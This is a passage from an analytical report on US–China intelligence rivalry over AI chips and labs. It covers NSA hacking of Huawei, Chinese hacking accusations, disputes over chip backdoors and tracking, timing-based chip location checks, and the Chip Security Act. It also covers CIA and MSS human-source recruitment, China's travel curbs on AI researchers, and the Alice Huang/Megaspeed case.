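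Chinese officials have reportedly come close to an admission of hacking once, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that they had linked intrusions into American infrastructure to Washington's support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. Beijing still publicly denies any involvement. The remarks apparently concerned infrastructure that would matter in a war, and Chinese officials have said nothing comparable about chip designs or AI labs.

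## American access to Chinese networks and hardware

Beijing responds to accusations of hacking by accusing the United States of it too. The strongest public evidence of American hacking in China comes from NSA files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, gave to journalists in 2013. Some of them describe a hack of Huawei, which later became China's leading designer of AI chips.

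### The NSA inside Huawei

The NSA began an operation against Huawei called Shotgiant in early 2009, which The New York Times and Der Spiegel revealed in March 2014. Huawei was then best known for the routers and switches that carry phone and internet traffic, and American officials feared that China could spy through them. emptywheel's *How the NSA Deals with a Threat to Its Backbone Hegemony* (2014) quotes the NSA's concern that Huawei's "widespread infrastructure" would give China signals intelligence.

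The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei was working for the Chinese state, and it also wanted to spy through Huawei's equipment. HeraldNet's *NSA breached Chinese tech giant's servers* lists Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba among the countries of interest that used the equipment. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) quotes an NSA document: "We want to make sure that we know how to exploit these products."

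NSA hackers got into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen and monitored top executives' communications, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant*. ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* adds that they read the email of Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and obtained source code for various products and information on 1,400 customers. Der Spiegel quoted an NSA document whose writer complained that the agency had so much data it didn't know what to do with it.

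With similar access to Huawei today, the NSA could use a customer list to learn which companies have Ascend processors, and production records to learn whether Huawei made 200,000 or 800,000 of them in 2025. There is no public evidence that the NSA still has this kind of access.

William Plummer, a Huawei executive in the United States, said the NSA was doing to Huawei exactly what Americans had always accused China of doing through Huawei. He said that if the agency had been inside the company, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so publicly. The documents the newspapers published do not show whether the NSA found any link between Huawei and the Chinese army. The White House did not deny the operation, but said American agencies do not pass what they collect to American companies to make them more competitive.

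This evidence was leaked and has not been proved in court, but it is unusually good because the NSA was describing its own work to its own staff. The ACLU's *Huawei Powerpoint Slides* (2014) dates the agency's presentation on Shotgiant to 2010 and lists its legal authority as Executive Order 12333, which does not depend on Section 702. China's Ministry of State Security confirmed the break-in only in September 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US spy agency NSA hacked Huawei HQ*, and added little to what newspapers had reported nine years earlier. More evidence may come from the American side, as the Obama Presidential Library's *Records of the National Security Council regarding Edward Snowden's allegations* lists 407 electronic records about the Huawei story from the spring of 2014, though the government may withhold some of them.

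### Routers opened on the way to the customer

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published another NSA document from Snowden's collection, written in June 2010 by a manager in the unit that breaks into foreign networks. It describes how NSA staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed devices called beacons, repacked them and sent them on. Once the customer installed the machine, the beacon contacted the NSA and gave the agency access. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box.

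The published text names only one customer, Syria's state telephone company. The document therefore proves that the NSA could alter equipment bound for China, but not that it did. Chinese buyers had no way to know which equipment was safe. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that month to ask for rules of conduct, because customers would stop trusting American products.

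The NSA could also attack Chinese products. Der Spiegel published an NSA catalog of hacking tools from about 2008 that included ways to keep hidden access to Huawei routers and firewalls.

### How far the old evidence still applies

Beijing has spent the years since then replacing American technology. In 2019, according to the Financial Times, it told government offices to remove foreign computers and software within three years. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on a secret order, Document 79, requiring state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. In April 2025, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Xi Jinping called for an AI system whose hardware and software China completely controls. Reuters reported that November that new data centers with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips.

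These changes probably make intercepting shipments much less useful against China, because a ministry can buy Huawei routers in Shenzhen without any shipment from abroad. They do less to prevent hacking, because Shotgiant was partly an effort to learn how to break into Chinese equipment. The source code the NSA took in 2009 and 2010 must be largely out of date, but the agency may have collected newer code since. When a country moves all its networks onto a few domestic brands, a foreign service also has fewer products to learn to break into.

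American AI may help with that study. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen was worried about how quickly such models find software flaws, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

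### China's accusations

In September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. They said the hackers had used 41 tools. Of these, 16 were identical to NSA tools that an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in 2016 and 2017, and 23 more were 97% similar. The investigators also found that 98% of the activity fell between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. U.S. Eastern time.

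CyCraft used similar reasoning about the hackers of Taiwanese chip firms, and in either case an impostor could have kept the same working hours. Anyone could download the Shadow Brokers' files after the leak. But the university is a natural target for the NSA, and few other groups would have had both the tools and a reason to use them there. The accusation is probably true, though the published evidence doesn't prove it.

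In December 2024 China's national computer emergency center (CNCERT) announced attacks on two unnamed technology organizations and said it suspected an American intelligence agency. One organization designs advanced materials, and the center said hackers had used its software update server to infect more than 270 computers and steal trade secrets. The other works on smart energy and digital information, and the hackers allegedly got in through its Microsoft mail server. In January 2025 the center published more details, including network addresses and the hours when the hackers were active. The addresses belonged to relay machines in several countries, so they are weak evidence of who was using them.

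The most serious accusation came in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps Beijing time for China's communications, finance and power networks. According to the ministry, the hackers began in March 2022 by exploiting the messaging service on staff members' foreign-brand phones, later logged in with stolen passwords, and from August 2023 used 42 hacking tools to try to reach the main timing system. A CNCERT analysis compared one of the tools with DanderSpritz, an NSA program from the Shadow Brokers' leak. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation.

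China still cites this case in replies to Washington. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and FBI said they had seized internet domains used by hackers they linked to the Chinese state. The next day Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the United States had never responded about the time center, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026).

Outside analysts have mostly been skeptical of Chinese reports of this kind. Dakota Cary of the American security company SentinelOne argued in February 2024 that they recycled leaked American documents and lacked the technical evidence to check their claims. Cary thought the authorities had stopped trying to offer technical proof after mid-2023. The center's later reports contain more detail, perhaps in response to such criticism, but outsiders still have no independent access to the infected machines. SentinelOne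 sells its services to American customers, so Chinese readers may discount its conclusions much as Americans discount Qihoo 360's.

None of these victims is known to be an AI lab. The closest cases involve DeepSeek and Huawei. When DeepSeek reported large-scale attacks on its service in January 2025, Chinese state media said they came from American IP addresses. Those addresses don't show that the US government was involved, since criminals everywhere rent American servers. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three people they called NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks on the Asian Winter Games, and said the three had also attacked Huawei. The police published no evidence about Huawei that others could check.

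### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, the company's chip for Chinese customers (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, Associated Press). Two weeks earlier, Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement. The statement cites American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and unnamed American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, but it describes no actual backdoor.

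Nvidia denied the allegation within days. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers would exploit a backdoor. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip promoted by the NSA that gave the government a way to unlock users' messages. Researchers later found serious flaws in it. Nvidia was addressing Washington as much as Beijing, since it also opposed American proposals to build remote shutdown into chips.

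The denial is credible. Nvidia would risk its sales everywhere if someone found a kill switch, and no laboratory has reported one. But it is hard to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Nvidia also can't guarantee that an intelligence agency won't tamper with a server after it leaves the factory, as the NSA did with equipment bound for Cisco's customers.

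Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. Security may not have been the only motive, since a security warning is also an easy way to favor a domestic supplier such as Huawei, which could gain the sales Nvidia lost.

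The more powerful H200 met similar resistance. President Trump allowed its sale in December 2025, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that none had been sold by late February. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* says Beijing refused to let companies buy the chip, but the House committee says Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could exceed 400,000 chips. Beijing may have refused first and relented later. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s, which suggests it had shipped some.

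The American licenses require an independent laboratory in the United States to test the H200s before they go to China, a condition that would worry security officials in Beijing. There is no sign that American agencies have tampered with any of the H200s, but the requirement brings the chips into the country where tampering would be easiest for the NSA.

### Trackers in the boxes

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might end up in China. Its main sources were two people with direct knowledge. Five other people, who work in the server trade, said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. Investigators usually hid the trackers in the packaging. A person involved in a 2024 case described large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller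 ones inside the packaging and in the servers.

American customs officers used such devices to follow aircraft parts at least as early as 1985. A tracker can lead agents to a warehouse or repacking firm that isn't on any invoice, which can help them build a smuggling case while the goods are still moving. It can't reveal anything about the AI work later done on the chips, and it is of little use once someone finds it. Smugglers know to look for trackers. Reuters quoted a message from a criminal case in which one suspect told another to check carefully for one.

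The trackers show that American officials were willing to hide devices in AI servers bound for foreign buyers, but they have nothing to do with Nvidia's chips and don't support the claim about the H20. A Chinese customer who found one would have trouble telling whether it was a law enforcement tracker or something more harmful.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method through Erich Grunewald, who also worked on the 2024 estimate of smuggling. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that proves which chip it is, and the server measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometers of fiber-optic cable per millisecond. The signal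 has to go out and back, so:

maximum distance = 100 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and a server across the water in Singapore gets a reply from it in three milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 kilometers of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because a congested network or a busy chip also causes delay. A chip that is supposed to be in Johor but takes 30 milliseconds to answer might be in Shenzhen or might just have a bad connection. The servers also have to be close to the chips, since a 300-kilometer circle around a server in Hanoi, for example, includes part of southern China.

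A smuggler can't cheat by leaving a relay in Johor that passes the question to Shenzhen, because the detour adds time. Putting the chip's secret key on a computer in Johor would work, but chipmakers design the hardware to prevent anyone from extracting the key. The simplest way to evade the check is to disconnect the chip. One chip that stops responding may be broken, but if a customer's whole order stops responding within a week, investigators have a reason to visit. They usually lack such early warning now. The 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling might rise considerably if these checks were common.

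### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature for locating its chips by December 2025, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The feature measured communication delays between a chip and Nvidia's servers. The company presented the software, later called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional way for data center operators to monitor their chips, and repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware. Nvidia made the software generally available in 2026. A small program on each server, with publicly available source code, sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service but can't change the chips' settings.

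On 30 November 2026, as its chief executive prepared to face senators over chips that had reached China, Nvidia made the software compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

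Nvidia's monitoring software is a real but limited change. Nvidia says it covers over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips Epoch AI has counted worldwide. It monitors the older H100 and H200 but checks signed proof of identity only on newer generations. According to Nvidia's product description, the software groups chips by the location under which the customer enrolled them. The description does not mention timing signals. If the audits rely on what customers enter, a dishonest customer could give the wrong city. The audits' reliability depends largely on whether Nvidia uses the timing method it demonstrated in 2025.

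Congress may soon require more. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Two weeks later it decided to impose location checks on some customers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

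Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October Nvidia dismissed the diversion found by authorities and journalists as a drop in the ocean compared with the computing power China already has. But the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list amount to about a seventh of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which would be a substantial share even if half of the allegations are wrong.

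The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among methods including inspections, sworn statements by companies and timing signals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found in September that timing signals were the cheapest option, according to Infobae. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the version a House committee passed in March asks only for "periodic" inspections, which the owner could prepare for, while nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. The objection is strong, given the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement, which covers exported or transferred chips and so may not reach those already installed abroad.

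The act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

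### What Beijing would have to accept

A Chinese company that bought an H200 legally would have little reason to hide its location, since the chip's destination is already on the license. Its government would worry about the other data Fleet Intelligence reports, which includes how busy each chip is, how much power it draws and how well the connections between chips are working. This data goes to Nvidia, which American courts can compel to hand it over. Like readings from a compromised power system, it could show when a large training run started and stopped. On 30 November Nvidia also announced a team of former government staff to work with the American intelligence community, which won't have reassured Beijing.

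China's fear of remote shutdown is also plausible. The Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate chips, but Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify their licenses before going online. An American agency could then disable a chip by letting its license lapse, much as a command from China stopped some American solar inverters in 2024.

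Beijing's alternative is to do without American chips, and it seems willing to accept the drawbacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that permission to sell the H200 did not appear to change China's push to build its own AI hardware. But Chinese chips are scarce, and a technology executive told the Financial Times that all domestic suppliers had sold out. Even Northwestern Polytechnical University, the supposed victim of the NSA's 41 tools, has reportedly bought several H200s. When reporters asked about the purchase in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the situation, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

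Tracking chips may speed up the loss of what little Washington can see, because it could push Chinese buyers from Nvidia to Huawei. Americans hold records of Nvidia's sales but not of Huawei's. Location checks should still work well in Malaysia or Singapore, where operators need American suppliers and have less reason to refuse. Chinese companies that rent computing power there would be easier for Washington to monitor than those that stay at home, which gives Beijing one more reason to want the computing done in China.

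## Human sources in both countries

Tracking software can show that a chip is in Johor, but not what its owner plans to do with it. An informant might know, and could also explain activity that a satellite can only photograph. Epoch AI marks its identification of the owner and user of the chips at the VNET campus in Ulanqab as "speculative", and a cooling engineer who works there could probably confirm who they are. A researcher on a lab's training team could describe a model months before the lab announced it.

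The most valuable source would be someone who hears leaders decide whether to keep a promise. CIA director John Ratcliffe suggested on 5 December 2026 that American agencies have such insight into rival leaders, saying "We know when they're telling the truth and when they're not," according to WSOC-TV's *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter*. He gave no example and may have been thinking of intercepts. Spy chiefs tend to say such things in public, so the remark is weak evidence.

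A human source sees only part of an organization, may exaggerate to earn more, and may secretly work for the other side. Sharing what a source said could reveal the source's identity, and in China that person could be executed.

### How the CIA lost its network

In 2010 the CIA knew more about the inner workings of the Chinese government than it had for years, thanks to recruits deep inside the Beijing bureaucracy, some of them disgusted by corruption. By the end of that year their information was drying up, and by early 2011 senior officers realized that the sources were disappearing. *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a 2017 New York Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, reports that China killed or jailed 18 to 20 CIA sources by the end of 2012. At least a dozen were killed. Three former officials said one man was shot in front of his colleagues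 in the courtyard of a government building. In 2018 Foreign Policy magazine reported around 30 executions. These figures come from unnamed officials, and neither government has published a count.

The FBI and CIA investigated the losses together but disagreed about the cause. Some investigators suspected a mole, and in January 2018 the FBI arrested Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer (Goldman, *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested*). Prosecutors said that Chinese intelligence officers had offered Lee $100,000 in April 2010, a few months before the losses began. He had also kept a notebook with the real names of CIA sources. Lee pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to pass defense information to China and was sentenced to 19 years in prison. But the plea did not establish that he had betrayed the people who died, and since he had left the CIA in 2007,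 he may not have known the newer recruits.

Other investigators blamed the system that the CIA used to exchange messages with its sources, which Reuters described in 2022. The CIA had built hundreds of ordinary-looking websites about subjects such as sports and news. A source typed a password into what looked like a search box, and a message window opened. Many of the sites shared hidden code and sat at consecutive network addresses, so anyone who found one could find others. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, started from a single site and used only public data to find 885. A government that monitors its whole internet could then have looked up who visited them.

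A third group blamed carelessness. FBI agents came to believe that CIA officers in Beijing too often took the same routes to the same meeting places. Some officers met sources in a restaurant where Chinese agents had planted microphones and the waiters worked for Chinese intelligence.

These explanations are compatible, and Goldman reports that some former officials blame a combination of them. The websites best explain why so many sources vanished so fast, while Lee or a careless meeting could have given the Chinese their first lead. The losses slowed by 2013, but the newspaper's sources could not say why. The CIA probably had few good sources in Beijing while China was drafting the national AI plan it published in 2017.

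### Recruiting by video

The CIA set up a center devoted to China in 2021, and William Burns, then its director, said in 2023 that the agency had made progress in rebuilding its network there. In October 2024 it posted instructions in Mandarin on how to make contact safely. On 1 May 2025 it released two short films aimed at officials worried about their place under Xi Jinping. The films drew more than five million views in a day, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). They appeared on YouTube and X, which China blocks, so many of the viewers were presumably outside the country. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people were unimpressed, even though the films played on anxieties they share.

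Another film, released in February 2026, showed an army officer who contacts the CIA after watching Xi's purges of generals. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, according to an unnamed CIA official, the earlier films had led to new sources inside China. "The videos are working, and their wall isn't perfect," the official said. But the agency gave no numbers, according to CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*. In March, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that it was not known whether any party or army members had signed up.

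The claim is plausible, since a single well-placed volunteer would justify the cost of the films. But the CIA would have reason to make it even if the films had failed, because the claim encourages hesitant people to write in and makes Chinese officials suspicious of one another. The MSS, which has an equal interest in saying the opposite, claims that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years, according to Global Times' *From military targets to businesses, CIA is aiming to leave almost nothing*.

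On 8 September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were legitimate targets, because information about these technologies sits in the private sector and not in ministries. Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american*, which draws on The New York Times, calls this a subtle departure from earlier administrations, which tried in public to separate spying for national security from spying for economic reasons. The White House's assurance after the Huawei leak was about not passing secrets to American firms. The government could still keep that assurance, because Ellis was talking about collecting secrets.

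Ellis also said that the CIA was taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. These officers recruit sources, but new ones need years to learn the work, so the larger class will not produce sources in Chinese labs soon. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports that Beijing accused the agency of "bandit logic".

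### The cases China publicizes

China's 2023 counterespionage law widened search powers and made it an offense to seek to align oneself with a spy organization. A Chinese official who responds to a CIA video could therefore be guilty of espionage before passing on any documents. A year later China extended its secrets law to cover "work secrets", a looser category of sensitive official information.

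The MSS and the secrets administration now publicize some espionage cases through social media, films and comics, according to Novosti's *Skandal u Kini*. The newest case was released on 23 November 2026. A ministry employee surnamed Ma was working abroad when a foreign intelligence officer befriended him, supposedly to practice Chinese. After Ma gave away an internal phone directory and other details, a colleague of the officer threatened to report him to Beijing unless he joined them. Ma signed an agreement and received a laptop and a monthly payment. Back in China, he sent documents through a secret website.

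A Chinese court sentenced a ministry employee to death for giving a foreign spy agency over 100 pieces of information, 35 of them state secrets, in return for more than one million yuan (about $150,000), according to Global Times' *Chinese ministry employee sentenced to death over espionage for foreign spy agency*. The authorities did not name the country, the ministry or the court, or say when he was sentenced, and nobody has independently verified the account, as ABC Color's *China divulga la condena a muerte de un funcionario por espionaje* (2026) notes.

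Other publicized cases began abroad. In August 2023 the MSS described two men whom it said the CIA had recruited, one while he was studying in Italy and the other in Japan. In June 2026 it described Zhang, a defense researcher who met the manager of a supposed investment consulting firm during a fellowship overseas. The firm paid him to consult on academic topics close to his own work. When he realized what he had disclosed, he turned down the recruiters and reported them, and the authorities did not punish him, according to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026).

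The MSS chooses which cases to publicize, and a spy recruited in Beijing would embarrass it more than one recruited in Rome. Still, it makes sense that recruitment would happen abroad, because a CIA officer in Beijing has to assume that cameras and watchers are everywhere, while a Chinese official on a foreign posting can go to dinner with whoever they like. None of these accounts involves an AI lab.

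### Keeping AI researchers at home

Controlling who travels is one defense against intelligence recruiters, if they work best abroad. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. By May 2026 some people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State companies had long held their executives' passports, but such limits were unusual at private firms. Officials chose people based on their importance to the country rather than their rank.

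Rules in force since 15 September also let Chinese authorities stop people from leaving the country if they are suspected of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that threaten industrial or technological security (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The number of families affected was unclear.

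The travel limits seem mainly meant to stop technology and talent from leaving China. Officials grew more worried after Meta bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese origins, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced the companies to undo. But the limits also make it harder for foreign intelligence services to recruit sources. An engineer who never leaves Hangzhou is hard for a foreign officer to meet, and one whose family has to stay behind is less likely to defect.

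The limits also create resentment, which recruiters look for. Founders are still moving to Singapore, and several recent arrivals cited the rules on relatives as a reason not to go back, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. "It's suffocating there," one said. Money may also be a motive, because shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen 91% and 85% from this year's highs. A former lab employee in Singapore can still call old colleagues and is far easier for the CIA to reach than anyone in China.

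### Chinese recruitment in the United States

Chinese recruiters can work more openly in America. In 2008 Beijing launched the Thousand Talents Program, which offered scientists and engineers abroad money and jobs to bring their research to China. About 600 of its recruits worked for American companies, according to a 2019 New York Times report that Tromblay cites. Joining such a program is usually legal, and many members did nothing wrong. Members break the law when they take their employer's secrets with them or lie about the arrangement.

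The application itself can be a way to get secrets. Yu Long had worked for the defense contractor United Technologies, and when he applied, the Chinese side asked for documents from that job to support his claims, Tromblay writes. After American scrutiny grew, China took the list of members offline and started a program for "high-end foreign experts", which seeks senior staff at internationally known companies. Tromblay calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese espionage, but the claim is hard to test because nobody knows what successful hackers took.

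State officers also pose as businesspeople or academics. The best-proven example is Xu Yanjun, an officer of the MSS's Jiangsu department. Under a false name, he helped arrange for a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017, then asked for more and more technical detail. The FBI found out, took over the correspondence and lured Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. An American jury convicted him in 2021. Also in 2017, a supposed headhunter on LinkedIn approached Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, who sold secrets and is serving 20 years. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 internet domains that it said Chinese intelligence used to recruit spies online. 凤凰网's *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a Chinese commentary, counts this claim among American accusations made without proof.

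Officers can also put pressure on people who have ties to China. Yuance Chen was living in Oregon after closing his warehouse business when someone contacted him in 2021 about a vague opportunity, and he flew to China to hear more. The MSS then assigned him to recruit US Navy personnel. He and an associate, Liren Lai, have pleaded guilty. Lai's lawyers wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS no", according to Mint. Defense lawyers have reason to argue this, but family in China can be real leverage. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government brought an 82-year-old man to New Jersey to press his son to return to China, and a jury convicted three of them in 2023. They did not ask the son to spy, but the same pressure could make someone hand over files.

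Mint reports that an unnamed European intelligence agency estimates that around 600,000 people work for the Chinese state on "intelligence and security matters". Because the figure includes security work, it must count many people who watch Chinese citizens at home and never recruit a foreigner. The US Department of Homeland Security alone has about 260,000 employees, few of whom are spies. The estimate is therefore little help in judging how many Chinese officers are trying to get into American labs.

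### The House hearing of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up. Frank Cilluffo of Auburn University said the MSS today would be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place people in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI could help detect human spying. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has told agencies to help protect American AI but, unlike for quantum computing, has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program for it.

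The witnesses' reasoning is sound, since any competent intelligence service would want a source at OpenAI or Anthropic. But coverage of the hearing mentions no case of the MSS recruiting one. The best-documented insider case in AI, Linwei Ding's, has no known link to an intelligence service.

In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the same committee, Feith proposes that the government help labs vet staff and investigate suspicious approaches. He wants labs to look at employees' access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, none of which depends on birthplace.

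### What nationality can show

The MSS has a large pool of people to approach in American AI labs who speak its language and may have parents in China. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had taken it in the United States. Chinese labs employ few Americans, so the CIA's best prospects there may be Chinese researchers who have spent time in the United States. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that about a quarter of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers had once studied or worked in the United States.

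A large pool of possible recruits does not make any one of them a likely spy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American labs employ 2,000 Chinese nationals and ten of them secretly work for Beijing. A security office that treated nationality as a warning sign would wrongly suspect 1,990 people, 99.5% of those it flagged, and would miss Americans like Mallory.

Some officials point to China's National Intelligence Law. On 5 December Ratcliffe was asked about Alice Huang, a businessperson suspected of working with Chinese intelligence, and replied that any Chinese national is required to share information with the Chinese government (Barnes and Haberman, *CIA chief broadly confirms Alice Huang’s ties to Chinese intelligence*). The legal scholar Clarke (2026) responds in *No, New York Times* that this would apply equally to every Chinese citizen, so it is not evidence about any one person.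 The law requires cooperation but sets no specific penalty for refusing. It allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, which may or may not cover a refusal. Clarke adds that the wording hardly matters, because the state can threaten people whatever the law says. Labs therefore have good reason to protect their Chinese staff from pressure, but should not presume from this that staff have given in to it.

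Suspicion spread too widely under the U.S. Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Many of its cases were about whether academics had disclosed Chinese posts or funding. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. Some of the rest were in China or awaiting trial, which partly explains the low conviction rate.

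Several prosecutions of professors failed. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after arresting him. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree on a verdict. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information to press Hu to spy for the United States. In 2024, an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The initiative also won convictions, including those of Xu and of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in Thousand Talents.

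The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in the cases but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 American faculty members of Chinese descent around that time, 61% had thought about leaving the country. Those who leave often take their skills to China.

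The damage also makes real spies harder to catch. When a stranger offers a Chinese engineer at an American lab a well-paid consulting job, that engineer may be the only person who knows. Zhang reported such an offer to the MSS and was not punished, but an engineer in California who remembers Hu's case may decide that calling the FBI is riskier than keeping quiet.

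## Megaspeed, Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had been listening to a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, and had found that she was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators already suspected of sending Nvidia's chips to China. The officials cited in the story said she was passing information to Beijing. Prosecutors have not charged her or Megaspeed, and American officials have since disagreed about whether she was a spy.

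### The chips that nobody can place

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors. According to Thairath, a Thai newspaper relaying a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road spun it off in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company that Alice Huang controlled, about five months after the first broad American chip controls. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. Such rentals were legal until the remote access rule of November 2026, so its Chinese customers are not in themselves evidence of smuggling.

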